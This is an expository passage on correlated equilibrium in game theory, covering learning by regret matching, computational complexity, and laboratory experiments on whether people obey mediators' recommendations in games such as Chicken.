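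Anirban Kar, Indrajit Ray and Roberto Serrano (2010), in *A Difficulty in Implementing Correlated Equilibrium Distributions*, showed that a wide class of correlated equilibria in Chicken cannot be fully implemented in Nash equilibrium when the same rules have to work for a range of payoffs. They used a condition due to Eric Maskin. Suppose an outcome is the intended one for some payoffs, and the payoffs then change, but no player comes to prefer an alternative to it that they did not already prefer. Full implementation requires that the outcome remain the intended one. If nobody wanted to deviate before the change, nobody wants to deviate after it, so the old equilibrium survives and still produces that outcome.

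In the running example, a designer who always wants the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff cannot guarantee that the drivers will play it. When a crash pays 0, the best plan makes the three other outcomes equally likely. If a crash instead pays each driver −1, drivers told to yield risk a larger loss by daring, so the best plan can recommend mutual yielding half the time, and the total rises from 5.33 to 5.5. But the old plan never leads to a crash, so the change makes it no less attractive relative to any alternative. Any rules that produced the old plan as an equilibrium before will still do so, and the drivers may stay with it.

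## Learning and computing correlated equilibria

Players who meet repeatedly can use their memory of earlier rounds as another substitute for a mediator. Suppose the two drivers play Chicken every morning and never talk. The *record of play* is the share of mornings on which each action profile has occurred. It is a probability distribution over action profiles, so we can check whether it is a correlated equilibrium.

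The drivers' choices can be correlated in the record even if they choose independently each morning. If Row dares on odd days and Column dares on even days, neither randomises, but the outcomes occur with the same frequencies as if they had used a public coin. *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2000) describes the shared history as a natural coordination device.

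### Two kinds of regret

A player's *external regret* is how much higher their average payoff would have been if they had used the best single action in every round, with the other players' actions unchanged. *Swap regret* is the corresponding gain from the best replacement rule, which can have a different substitute for each action, such as "paper whenever I played rock, and scissors whenever I played paper".

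Write z(a) for the share of rounds with profile a. Player i's average gain from always playing bᵢ, and from playing bᵢ only in the rounds where they played aᵢ, are

Σ z(a) [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a)] and Σ z(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) [uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ)],

where the first sum runs over all profiles and the second over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. If the first is never positive, z satisfies the CCE conditions. If the second is never positive, z satisfies the obedience conditions. So if everyone's external regret vanishes over time, the record approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, and if everyone's swap regret vanishes, it approaches the set of correlated equilibria.

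The earlier rock-paper-scissors plan, in which the players always match, shows the difference between external and swap regret. If two players' past moves follow this plan, neither has any external regret. But either player would have won every round by replacing rock with paper, paper with scissors and scissors with rock, so if a win is worth 1, each player's swap regret is 1 per round.

### Regret matching

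Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found the first procedure that leads to correlated equilibrium, in 1997. Their players forecast what the others will do and best respond to the forecasts. The forecasts are *calibrated*, so that, for example, Column dares on 40% of the mornings for which Row's forecast was 40%. Hart and Mas-Colell's *regret matching* needs no forecasts. After each round, every player does the following:

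1. Take the action j that they have just played.
2. For each other action k, work out how much higher their average payoff over all rounds would be if they had played k whenever they played j. Call this R(j, k), and set it to zero if it is negative.
3. Switch to k with probability R(j, k)/μ, and otherwise repeat j.

The constant μ must be large enough that there is always some chance of repeating j. In Chicken, a driver who changes action alone gains or loses exactly 1, so any μ above 1 works, and this example uses μ = 2. A driver's regret for daring is the number of crashes minus the number of rounds in which only that driver dared, all divided by the number of rounds so far. Their regret for yielding is the number of rounds in which both yielded minus the number in which only the other driver dared, all divided by the same total.

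Here is one possible run, starting with a crash. The regrets are for the action just played.

| Round | Row | Column | Row's regret | Column's regret | Chance Row switches | Chance Column switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dares | dares | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | dares | dares | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | yields | yields | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 4 | dares | yields | 1/4 | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
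| 5 | dares | yields | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From then on, Row dares and Column yields every morning, and the early crashes become a negligible part of the record. If Column, rather than Row, had switched after round 3, they could have ended up in the opposite equilibrium.

The chance of repeating an action is essential. Suppose instead that drivers always switch when they have any regret. After a crash, both yield, then both regret yielding and dare. They alternate between crashing and yielding together forever. This record is not a correlated equilibrium, because crashes are more common than either outcome in which only one driver yields. Hart and Mas-Colell make the same point with a coordination game.

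Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if all players use regret matching, the frequencies with which they have played each combination of actions approach the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. The idea is easiest to see in a variant where the player uses regrets to define flows of probability between actions, then chooses probabilities that make the flow into each action equal the flow out. The mediator in the existence proof does the same against a known critic, using the critic's objections instead of regrets.

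The player's total positive regrets form a vector. When the flows balance, the expected change in the regrets is perpendicular to this vector, whatever the other players do. By Pythagoras's theorem, the vector's expected squared length grows by at most a constant each round. After t rounds its length is at most of order √t, so average regret is at most of order 1/√t.

The variant works against any opponents, whereas opponents who knew that a player was using plain regret matching could keep that player's regret positive. An even simpler rule for external regret is to play each action with probability proportional to the regret for not having played it throughout. If everyone uses this rule, the record approaches the CCE set.

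Regret matching requires players to know their own payoff table and what everyone has done, but not the other players' payoffs. Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* requires only that players know their own past actions and payoffs. They don't even need to know how many other players there are. They use the payoffs from rounds in which they played an action k to estimate what they would have received by playing k in other rounds.

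### What convergence leaves open

These theorems are about long-run frequencies, and the players' behaviour need not settle down. In matching pennies, the frequency of each outcome approaches 1/4, but the players never stop switching. If they did, one of them would lose every round and come to regret not switching.

More generally, if the record becomes a correlated equilibrium and stays one, nobody has any regret and everybody repeats their last action forever. Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the record either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises or keeps leaving the set of correlated equilibria, though by ever smaller distances. In Chicken, for example, the record cannot converge to a plan with a 5% chance of a crash, 35% for each outcome in which only one driver yields, and 25% for both yielding. That plan satisfies every obedience condition strictly, so the drivers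 would lose all regret before the record reached it and would then repeat their last actions forever.

Players can have no regret and still do badly. If the drivers cycle through a crash, a morning when only Row dares and a morning when only Column dares, neither has any swap regret, but their play has the same distribution as the earlier plan with no mutual yielding, which gives each only 5/3 on average. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, knew of no way to use these learning procedures to find the *best* correlated equilibrium. In valid utility games, however, players with vanishing external regret achieve at least half of the best possible value in the long run, because the earlier proof of this bound for a mediator's plan considers only deviations to a fixed action.

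### Linear programming

Somebody who knows all the payoffs can calculate a correlated equilibrium directly. A *linear program* maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities. With n players who have m actions each, the program has:

- mⁿ variables, one for the probability of each action profile;
- n × m(m − 1) obedience conditions;
- one equation that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and mⁿ conditions that keep them from being negative.

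The objective can be the total payoff or any other linear function of the probabilities. For two players with 100 actions each, the linear program has 10,000 variables and 19,800 obedience conditions, which a computer can handle routinely. Linear programs can be solved in *polynomial time*, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

A Nash equilibrium also requires the players to randomize independently, which is not a linear condition. In 2006, researchers proved that finding one is *PPAD-complete*, even with two players.

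PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. It can be described using a building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one corridor leading in and at most one leading out. If you start in a room with a way out but no way in, you can never return to a room you have visited, because the starting room has no way in and you have already used the only way into each of the others. The building is finite, so you must eventually reach a dead end. A short program tells you which corridors each room has, but the number of rooms and the length of the walk can both be exponential in the length of the program. A problem is in PPAD if we can translate it into a search for such a dead end, and it is PPAD-complete if we can also translate every other problem in PPAD into it. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

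With three players, the probabilities in a Nash equilibrium can be irrational even if every payoff is a whole number. Finding them exactly is complete for the complexity class FIXP, as *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) recounts. But a game with whole-number payoffs always has a correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities, because the corners of the polytope of correlated equilibria solve linear equations with whole-number coefficients.

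Papadimitriou and Roughgarden argue that these results matter for game theory because an equilibrium that nobody can compute is a doubtful model of behaviour. They quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your PC cannot find it, then neither can the market." The computational advantage of correlated equilibrium is less clear in stochastic games, where some versions of the problem are also PPAD-complete.

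### Many players

The linear program becomes unmanageable as the number of players grows. If 30 drivers each choose between a bridge and a tunnel, there are only 60 obedience conditions but more than a billion action profiles. The game still has a short description, because each driver's delay depends only on how many others choose the same route. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to find a correlated equilibrium of many games with short descriptions in polynomial time, without listing the profiles.

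Papadimitriou and Roughgarden start from the contest between the mediator and the critic. The critic's problem, called the *dual*, is to find weights on the objections that win a positive amount against every profile. It has only about nm² variables, but mⁿ constraints. It has no solution, because the mediator can answer any known weights with independent lotteries, as in the existence proof. They try to solve it anyway, and call their method "ellipsoid against hope".

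The *ellipsoid algorithm* keeps track of a rounded region that must contain any solution. Each step works as follows:

1. Take the centre of the region as a candidate critic.
2. Find the mediator's answer to this critic by balancing flows, separately for each player.
3. The answer shows that the candidate fails. It also rules out every other critic on one side of a plane through the region, so cut that side away and enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid.

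After polynomially many steps, the region is too small to contain a solution. The mediator's answers so far then together defeat every critic, so by duality some weighted average of them is a correlated equilibrium. A second linear program finds the weights, and it is small because it has one variable per answer instead of one per profile.

To carry out the plan, a mediator picks one of the answers according to these weights and then draws each player's action independently from that answer, so the mediator never has to write down the billion probabilities.

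The second program does require each player's expected payoff under each answer. In the example, this means finding the probability that exactly r of the other drivers take the bridge. We can compute this by adding the drivers one at a time. If the next driver takes the bridge with probability w, the new probability of r drivers is (1 − w) times the old probability of r, plus w times the old probability of r − 1. This takes a few hundred small calculations. Similar shortcuts work for games on networks and for games made up of many two-player games.

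Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar later found that the method can fail to produce an *exact* correlated equilibrium because of how it rounds numbers. Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, fixed this with a variant in which the mediator answers each critic with a single action profile.

These algorithms are much better than learning when high precision matters. If regret shrinks like 1/√t, each additional decimal place takes a hundred times as many rounds, while the ellipsoid method's running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits.

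### Finding the best equilibrium

In large games, finding the best correlated equilibrium can be much harder than finding one. Suppose each person in a network chooses red or blue and gets a payoff of 1 for every neighbour who chooses the other colour. If everybody chooses by tossing a fair coin, nobody can gain by choosing differently, so one correlated equilibrium is easy to find.

The total payoff is highest when as many links as possible join people with different colours. Any colouring that achieves this is a Nash equilibrium, since a person who gained by switching would increase the number of such links. The best correlated equilibrium therefore has this maximum total, and calculating it means solving the *maximum cut* problem. This problem is *NP-hard*, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check.

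The ellipsoid method fails here because the dual problem now includes a proposed upper limit on the total payoff. Testing that limit can require checking whether any of the mⁿ profiles exceeds it. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden proved that finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard for several classes of games, including congestion games and many games on networks.

Symmetry can make the problem easy again. In the earlier market-entry game, the mediator drew the number of entrants and then picked the firms at random. With 30 firms, the same approach needs 31 probabilities instead of a billion. This does not lower the maximum total payoff, because averaging a correlated equilibrium over all relabellings of the firms gives another correlated equilibrium with the same total payoff.

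The full program can be too large to solve in time for air traffic decisions. *Scalable Coordination with Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria via Reduced-Rank Structure* (Im, Fridovich-Keil and Topcu, 2026) simulates a coordinator that recommends which aircraft five airlines should send to the runways, allowing for uncertainty about the airlines' costs. The coordinator has four minutes for each decision, but solving the full program took longer than that once there were nine aircraft. A shortcut that only mixes pure-strategy equilibria stayed within the limit with 14 aircraft, but led to higher delay costs than the full program. A public signal could implement any such mixture, so the shortcut loses any benefit from private recommendations.

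### Many actions

A game can also be large because each player has many actions. Suppose payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and call a plan an *ε-correlated equilibrium* if no replacement rule would gain any player more than ε on average. This gain must include every change the rule makes. If a plan recommends each of a player's 1,000 actions equally often, changing the response to any one recommendation can gain the player at most 0.001 on average, even if changing all of them would gain a lot.

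With N actions, standard algorithms reduce external regret to ε in about log N/ε² rounds. Until 2023, the best algorithms for swap regret needed about N log N/ε² rounds. That year, two teams independently found methods that need roughly (log N)^(1/ε) rounds, leaving out smaller factors, which is much faster for large N. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues published theirs in 2024 in *From External to Swap Regret 2.0*, and Peng and Rubinstein published theirs the same year in *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria*.

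The new algorithm stacks d external-regret learners in levels and plays the average of their d recommendations. The top learner rarely changes its recommendation. Each time it does, the learner below restarts and changes its own recommendation many times before the top one changes again, and so on down the stack. A replacement rule replaces the top learner's current recommendation with another fixed one. Over the period in which the top recommendation stays the same, the learner below does at least as well as any fixed choice, up to ε. So replacing one level's recommendations gains at most ε more than using the next level's recommendations instead.

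Summing these gains over all the levels cancels the payoffs of the intermediate levels, leaving only the difference between the highest possible payoff and the top learner's payoff, which is at most 1. Dividing by d gives a swap regret of at most ε + 1/d. If one learner needs M rounds, the stack needs Mᵈ, which explains the exponent.

The improvement is large when ε is fixed and N grows. Going from a thousand actions to a million doubles log N, so with ε = 1/4 the new bound grows by a factor of about 2⁴ = 16, while the old one grows by a factor of 2,000. But at ε = 0.01 the exponent is around 100, so the older algorithms are better unless N is astronomically large. Both teams proved that this trade-off is unavoidable, because every algorithm needs either nearly N/ε² rounds or a number that grows exponentially with some power of 1/ε.

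The fast methods also count a player's mixed strategy in each round rather than the single action drawn from it. If players must commit to single actions, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to N.

Peng and Rubinstein also used their algorithm to show that two players can need far less communication to find an approximate correlated equilibrium than an approximate Nash equilibrium. Suppose each player has N actions and knows only their own payoffs. For a fixed ε, they can find an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium by exchanging only a power of log N bits. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can take nearly N² bits, about as many as sending a whole payoff table.

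### How many outcomes a plan needs

A mediator might prefer a plan that uses only a few action profiles. *Settling the Support Complexity of Correlated Equilibria* (Soleymani, Jaillet and colleagues, 2026) determines how many are needed in two-player games. In the worst case, an ε-correlated equilibrium needs on the order of log²N/ε⁴ profiles, whereas an approximate CCE needs only log N/ε². Yakov Babichenko and colleagues had shown in 2014 that log²N/ε⁴ is always enough. The 2026 paper shows that some games need that many, provided that ε is small but not too small relative to N.

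The hard cases are zero-sum games in which a coin toss decides who wins at each profile. Suppose there are N = 1,024 rows and Row can infer from a recommendation that Column will play one of five particular columns. Each row wins against all five with probability 1/32, so about 32 rows do, and Row will switch to one of them. With ten possible columns, about one row is still expected to win against them all. Row will therefore obey only if each recommendation leaves at least about log N columns possible. Column must be equally unsure about Row's play. So the plan must use at least about log N rows, each paired with at least about log N columns, for a total of at least about log²N profiles.

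In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), players decide whether to accept recommendations before hearing them, so each recommendation can reveal exactly what the other player will do. A list of about log N profiles is enough to keep the players uncertain when they decide. In a zero-sum game, independently combining two near-optimal strategies that each use about log N/ε² actions already gives a list of the length that a correlated equilibrium needs. Correlation therefore cannot shorten the list by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

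The result also limits how quickly players can learn. They play at most t different profiles in t rounds, so in these games the empirical distribution of their actual moves cannot be an ε-correlated equilibrium until they have played on the order of log²N/ε⁴ rounds.

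## Whether people follow recommendations

A mediator's plan works only if the players expect each other to obey. To test whether people obey, economists have paid them to play small games with recommendations.

### Four devices in one game of Chicken

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had 192 people, mostly undergraduates, play Chicken for money. Each player got 7 if both yielded and 0 if both dared. If only one dared, that player got 9 and the other got 3. Everyone played 40 rounds against changing opponents, and in 20 of them a computer privately recommended an action to each player. The players knew the probabilities behind the recommendations, and the instructions stressed that following them was optional. Each session used one of four devices to generate the recommendations.

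| Device | Payoff if all obey | Share obeyed | Share expected if players ignored it | Payoff earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes without a crash, 1/3 each | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 5.44 |
| Public coin for who dares | 6 | 67% | 50% | 5.65 |
| Crash 20%, one dares 80% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 5.18 |
| Both yield 80%, one dares 20% | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 5.35 |

The fourth column matters because players who ignore the device and randomise as in the mixed equilibrium will still do what it recommends about half the time. Compared with that baseline, players responded clearly to the first two devices and barely to the others. With the first device, they dared 74% of the time when told to dare and 27% when told to yield. With the third, they dared 48% and 37% of the time.

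The fourth device is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player told to yield knows that the other has probably been told to yield too, and expects 8 from daring against about 6.6 from obeying. People followed about three quarters of its recommendations to yield at first, but only about half by the end. Deference to the experimenter may explain the higher rate in the early rounds.

The third device is harder for the theory to explain, because it satisfies every obedience condition but people obeyed it only 53% of the time. Forges and Ray report this figure as the obedience rate for devices that are not equilibria, compared with about 75% for those that are, but the third device is an equilibrium with low payoffs. Duffy and Feltovich conclude that correlated equilibria probably matter in practice only if they improve on the Nash equilibria. If so, a mediator would find it hard to do the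 kind of harm that the theory permits.

The good devices did not raise players' payoffs much, though. Players averaged 5.39 without recommendations, and none of the differences in payoffs between the devices was statistically significant. With the first device, 14% of rounds ended in a crash, an outcome it never recommends.

### Doubt about the other player

Timothy Cason and Tridib Sharma had run a similar experiment in 2007. Players earned 39 each if both yielded and 3 each if both dared. If only one dared, that player earned 48 and the other earned 9. The device recommended that both yield a quarter of the time, and otherwise that one dare and the other yield. Duffy and Feltovich estimate that players in the basic version followed recommendations roughly 80% of the time.

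This device recommends mutual yielding as often as the obedience conditions allow, so a player told to yield expects 21 from either action if the other player obeys. Even slight doubt about the other player's obedience can therefore make daring the better choice. If the other player follows each recommendation only 80% of the time, daring is worth 22.8 and yielding 22.2, so a player who correctly guessed that rate would disobey.

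Cason and Sharma then replaced the opponent with a robot that players knew would always obey. People followed the recommendations more often, and their play now fit the correlated equilibrium. The result held when another person received the robot's earnings, which suggests that most of the disobedience had come from doubt that the opponent would obey, rather than from envy or generosity. Duffy and Feltovich interpret the same study as showing that social preferences and simple mistakes also played some role.

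Doubt can also explain why the low-paying device failed. If everybody obeys it, a player told to dare expects 6 from daring and 5.67 from yielding. But given how often people actually obeyed, both actions were worth about 5.4, so the player no longer had a reason to obey. Duffy and Feltovich found that people who followed this device more often earned no more, whereas people who followed the first two devices more often did. People were also somewhat more likely to obey if obeying had worked for them before, although past success explained little of their behaviour.

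Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues (2024), in *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices*, tried to compare a public coin with the private three-way plan on equal terms. They chose a game of Chicken in which following either one gives each player 14 on average. If both players yield, each gets 14; if only one dares, that player gets 17 and the other gets 11; if both dare, each gets 2. Ninety-six people, in twelve groups of eight, played 20 rounds with random rematching within their group. Half the groups had the public coin and half had the private plan.

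The payoffs also meant that a player with the private device would lose exactly 3 by disobeying either recommendation if the other player obeyed. But people followed 75% of recommendations to yield and 65% of recommendations to dare, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The difference makes more sense when we calculate the gain from obeying using the rates at which the other players actually obeyed.

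| Recommendation | Gain if the other obeys | Gain at actual obedience rates | Share obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public device, yield | 9 | 5.3 | 88% |
| Private device, yield | 3 | 2.4 | 75% |
| Public device, dare | 3 | 1.5 | 69% |
| Private device, dare | 3 | 0.05 | 65% |

The ranking by actual gain matches the ranking by obedience, but four figures are weak evidence. Yielding is also the safer action, and Bone and colleagues suggest this may have attracted people regardless of the advice. In the mixed equilibrium of this game, players yield three quarters of the time without any advice, so the 75% alone is not evidence of obedience. Better evidence is that people with the private device dared 65% of the time when told to dare and only 25% when told to yield.

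### Is the arithmetic too hard?

A referee suggested to Duffy and Feltovich that people might follow a device only if they can easily infer what the other player has heard. The conditional probabilities are always 0, 1/2 or 1 with the two successful devices, but involve thirds or ninths with the others.

Difficulty with the calculation cannot fully explain why people disobey. Bone and colleagues explained in their instructions what each recommendation reveals and why obeying is the better choice if the other player obeys. They started the experiment only when everyone had answered a test correctly. People with the private device still disobeyed 28% of the time. Bone and colleagues had also told them, correctly, that disobeying might be better if the other player disobeyed.

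Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024), in *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, removed doubt and fairness concerns between players by having people act as the mediator. Each person designed devices for pairs of robots that followed a recommendation only when doing so maximised their expected payoff. The designer earned nothing unless the robots followed every recommendation. If they did, the designer's earnings rose with the payoff of the worse-off robot. Each designer had five attempts at each of five games.

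In two versions of Chicken, 93% and 96% of people designing recommendations for robots found a correlated equilibrium, but only 18% and 30% found the best fair one. Their first designs usually recommended mutual yielding too often for the robots to obey, and later designs tended to recommend it less often than they could have. In the prisoner's dilemma, only 37% found the one workable recommendation, which is for both players to defect, and many kept recommending cooperation. With feedback, people seem fairly good at sensing what others will obey, but less good at finding the exact limit. They have the most trouble when players will not accept the outcome that the designer prefers.

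### Codes instead of recommendations

In theory, a mediator can use any code, as long as the players agree on what it means. In *Coordination via correlation*, Duffy, Lai and Lim (2016) tested whether people can work out the meaning for themselves. Their 214 subjects in Hong Kong played 60 rounds of the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to choose the same action but disagree about which. The two players got 9 and 3 if both chose X, 3 and 9 if both chose Y, and nothing otherwise.

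At the start of each round, a computer made the same announcement to both players. In some sessions it announced "X" or "Y", and in others "@" or "#". The instructions never called this a recommendation or suggested using it. Among people who kept changing partners, the share of rounds in which the two players matched was:

- 91% with X and Y;
- 58% with the symbols;
- 55% with no announcement.

By the last ten rounds, the first figure had risen to 99% and the second to 67%. One group using the symbols reached perfect coordination, and different groups settled on different meanings for them.

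An announcement of "X" has no more authority than one of "@", but it makes one way of responding obvious. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an obvious choice a *focal point*. The plain announcements worked without anybody advising the players to follow them, so focal points can produce much of the behaviour that might look like deference. But this experiment used only public signals, so neither player had to work out what the other had seen.

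### Unequal payoffs

People may also disobey a recommendation because it seems unfair. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, give the example of a traffic light beside a foul-smelling chemical plant. The driver at the red light must wait in the smell while the other drives through. If the smell is bad enough, the waiting driver may prefer to run the light and risk a collision.

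In each of six games, the computer picked one player, with equal chances, to receive a large payoff M and the other to receive a smaller payoff n. If either player disobeyed alone, both got nothing. People nearly always followed the recommendation that favoured them. They were less likely to follow the one that favoured the other player when the gap between M and n was larger or when n, the amount they would lose by disobeying, was smaller.

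Anbarcı and colleagues explain this with *inequity aversion*. If a player loses α units of satisfaction for each unit by which they fall behind, obeying the unfavourable recommendation is worth n − α(M − n), while mutual failure is worth 0. The player therefore disobeys if α exceeds 7/3 in the game with payoffs of 10 and 7, or 1/12 in the game with payoffs of 13 and 1.

But doubt about whether the other player will obey predicts the same pattern. A player who doesn't care about fairness should obey the unfavourable recommendation only if they think the other player will obey with probability at least M/(M + n), which is 59% in the first game and 93% in the second. In all the comparisons that Anbarcı and colleagues designed, the game with the higher required probability is also the one where a smaller α is enough to make a player disobey, so doubt and inequity aversion both predict less obedience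 in the same games. Such doubts would have been mostly mistaken, since people nearly always obeyed when the recommendation favoured them. But in the second game, a player has reason to disobey if they see more than a 7% chance that the other player will.

Some other results point to fairness or a taste for cooperation. In a related experiment with the public device, Bone and colleagues found that the cooperative outcome occurred more often in some games than in others, which suggests that people who disobey are often trying to reach it. Unequal chances seem to matter less than unequal outcomes. Anbarcı and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment by Kurz and colleagues in which changing each player's chance of getting the better recommendation had little effect on obedience.

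### Accepting a plan in advance

In a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), players decide whether to accept a whole plan before they hear their part of it. In 2020, Georgalos, Ray and Sen Gupta tested this with games much like Moulin and Vial's, in which commitment lets both players do better than in the only correlated equilibrium. Forges and Ray report that fewer than 10% of pairs accepted the plan, whether partners changed or stayed the same. Yet about 70% of people accepted a lottery with the same prizes when they chose individually. When people turned down the plan, 77% played the Nash equilibrium.

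The comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because a pair accepts only if both members do. If people decided independently, 49% of pairs would accept when 70% of people did, and a 10% acceptance rate among pairs would mean that about 32% of people accepted. The drop from 70% to about 32% is still large, and it shows that most people did not simply dislike the gamble.

The drop could be due to players doubting that their partner will accept. In Moulin and Vial's original game, suppose that accepting binds a player even if the partner declines, and that a partner who declines plays their Nash action. A player who accepts alone then gets 5/3 on average, compared with 3 if both decline. Accepting is better only if the partner accepts with probability at least 1/2, so if a third of people accept, the rest do better by refusing. Another reason, Forges and Ray suggest, is that a player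 fails to "win" in two of the plan's three outcomes.

### Correlation without a mediator

The earliest of these experiments, reported in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games* (Moreno and Wooders, 1998), had no device. Three players each chose a circle or a square. If all three chose the same shape, two allies won $7.50 each. Otherwise the third player won $15. Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to exchange typed messages, and any two of them could do so without the third seeing.

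In a Nash equilibrium the allies win at most a quarter of the time, because they cannot correlate their choices. If they secretly agree on a randomly chosen shape, they can win half the time. In 69 games, the allies chose the same shape 59 times and won 31 times (45%). Statistical tests rejected every mixture of the Nash equilibria, even allowing for mistakes. Several of the failures to match happened because one ally proposed a last-minute change and left the other unsure what to do. In further sessions, people played three times with new partners, and the allies failed to match in only one of the 40 second and third games.

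This is good evidence that people correlate their actions when they can talk privately. It is weaker evidence about whether people obey recommendations, because the allies wanted the same thing and neither could gain by breaking the agreement.

In the rounds of Duffy and Feltovich's experiment without recommendations, strangers who could not talk made broadly independent choices, and the overall shares of crashes, lone daring and mutual yielding were close to those of the mixed equilibrium. People may still expect correlation. In 2020, Cason, Sharma and Radovan Vadovič asked people to predict how others would play two-by-two games, and they predicted correlated actions even though the players had no device to coordinate them.

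Learning theories such as regret matching predict that correlation can emerge from repeated play. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2021) tested this in Chicken and one other game by checking whether long-run behaviour looked like independent play or like a fair and efficient correlated equilibrium. Anufriev and colleagues summarise the result as showing that people may learn to correlate without a correlation device. Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy (2019) instead simulated players who learn by an evolutionary process, and the simulations were a good fit to the results of two earlier experiments with recommendations.

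Players who stay paired can coordinate without the computer's announcements. Duffy and colleagues also had fixed pairs play the Battle of the Sexes for all 60 rounds. The pairs matched in 86% of rounds with plain announcements, 92% with coded ones and 87% with none, and the differences were not significant. Many pairs ignored the announcements and took turns, which required no randomness and gave each player the same average payoff of 6 as following them.

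## Why the timing of recommendations matters in games with several stages

In a one-shot game, a mediator can make recommendations only once, just before the players act. In a game with several stages, the mediator can give all the instructions at the start or give them stage by stage, and can also ask the players what they have seen along the way. Aumann's definition does not specify which of these to assume, so it can be extended to such games in several ways, which can lead to different outcomes.

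### Stop or enter

Forges and Ray illustrate this with a game from Roger Myerson. Player 1 first chooses whether to stop or enter. Stopping ends the game and gives each player 3. If player 1 enters, both players choose simultaneously from this table.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both players see a fair coin toss after player 1 enters. On heads they play (bottom, left), and on tails they play (top, right). Both are Nash equilibria of the second stage, so neither player gains by deviating. Each player's expected payoff is 4.5, which is more than the 3 player 1 would get by staying out, so player 1 enters.

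Now suppose the coin lands before player 1 decides whether to enter. On heads, player 1 enters and gets 7. On tails, player 1 would get only 2 by entering, so player 1 stops and takes 3. Learning the result early raises player 1's average payoff to 5 and lowers player 2's to 2.5.

Player 2 cannot average more than 3 if the players hear their full plans at the start. The plan "enter, then play top" gives player 1 at most 2, so player 1 would rather stop. Player 1 therefore enters only when planning to play bottom, which gives player 2 at most 2. A mediator who reveals everything early can still get the players to coordinate on (7, 2), which has the same total payoff as the late coin. But to give player 2 a share of the gain, the mediator must wait until after entry to tell player 1 whether to play top or bottom.

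In *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) use a similar game to show the problem with solving the last stage first and then valuing it at its average payoff. Player 1 can stop and receive 1.25, or enter a game worth either 2 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Entering looks better because it is worth 1.5 on average, but a player who has seen the whole plan in advance knows when to expect only 1, and stops. Revealing the plan early does no harm if the mediator draws the recommendations for different situations independently and, in each situation, a player expects the same payoff from obeying any recommendation they might receive.

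Sometimes the natural assumption is that players receive all their recommendations before play begins. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of a traffic coordinator that sends autonomous vehicles complete routing policies before they leave. Each vehicle can inspect its whole policy, and the coordinator does not need to communicate with the vehicles during the trip.

### Four definitions

The main definitions differ in what the mediator draws, when the players hear it and whether the mediator listens.

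| | What the mediator draws | What a player hears | A player must not gain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal-form correlated equilibrium** | A complete plan for every player, before the game | Their own complete plan, before the game | Replacing the plan with any other |
| **Equilibrium with an autonomous device** | New signals at each stage, which can depend on earlier signals but not on play | At each stage, what to do in that stage for each thing they might have seen | Disobeying at any stage |
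| **Extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE)** | A complete plan for every player, before the game | One move at a time, on reaching the decision | Disobeying at any decision and then continuing in any way |
| **Communication equilibrium** | New recommendations at each stage, which can depend on all reports so far | One move at a time, after reporting what they have seen | Lying, disobeying or doing both |

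The first definition applies Aumann's to complete plans instead of single actions. Von Stengel and Forges proposed the third, the EFCE, in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium* (2008). Older papers use the name "extensive-form correlated equilibrium" for equilibria with an autonomous device. We can picture the mediator in an EFCE as sealing a recommendation in an envelope for each decision a player might face. The mediator fills all the envelopes before the game, and players may open each one only when they reach its decision.

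In Myerson's game, the last three definitions all let the mediator reveal the result of the coin toss after player 1 enters. In an EFCE, for example, the mediator tosses the coin before the game and seals "top" or "bottom" in the envelope that player 1 opens after entering.

An autonomous device can achieve every normal-form outcome by sending everything at the first stage. A mediator in a communication equilibrium can achieve every outcome of an autonomous device by ignoring the reports. Forges and Ray give these inclusions for games in which the players move simultaneously at each stage. Myerson's game shows that the first inclusion is strict.

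An EFCE can also reproduce everything an autonomous device achieves. The device's signals don't depend on play, so the mediator can draw them all in advance and seal the resulting moves in envelopes. The players learn no more from the envelopes than they did from the device's signals, so they have no new reason to disobey.

But neither EFCE nor communication equilibrium contains the other. Two small examples show why.

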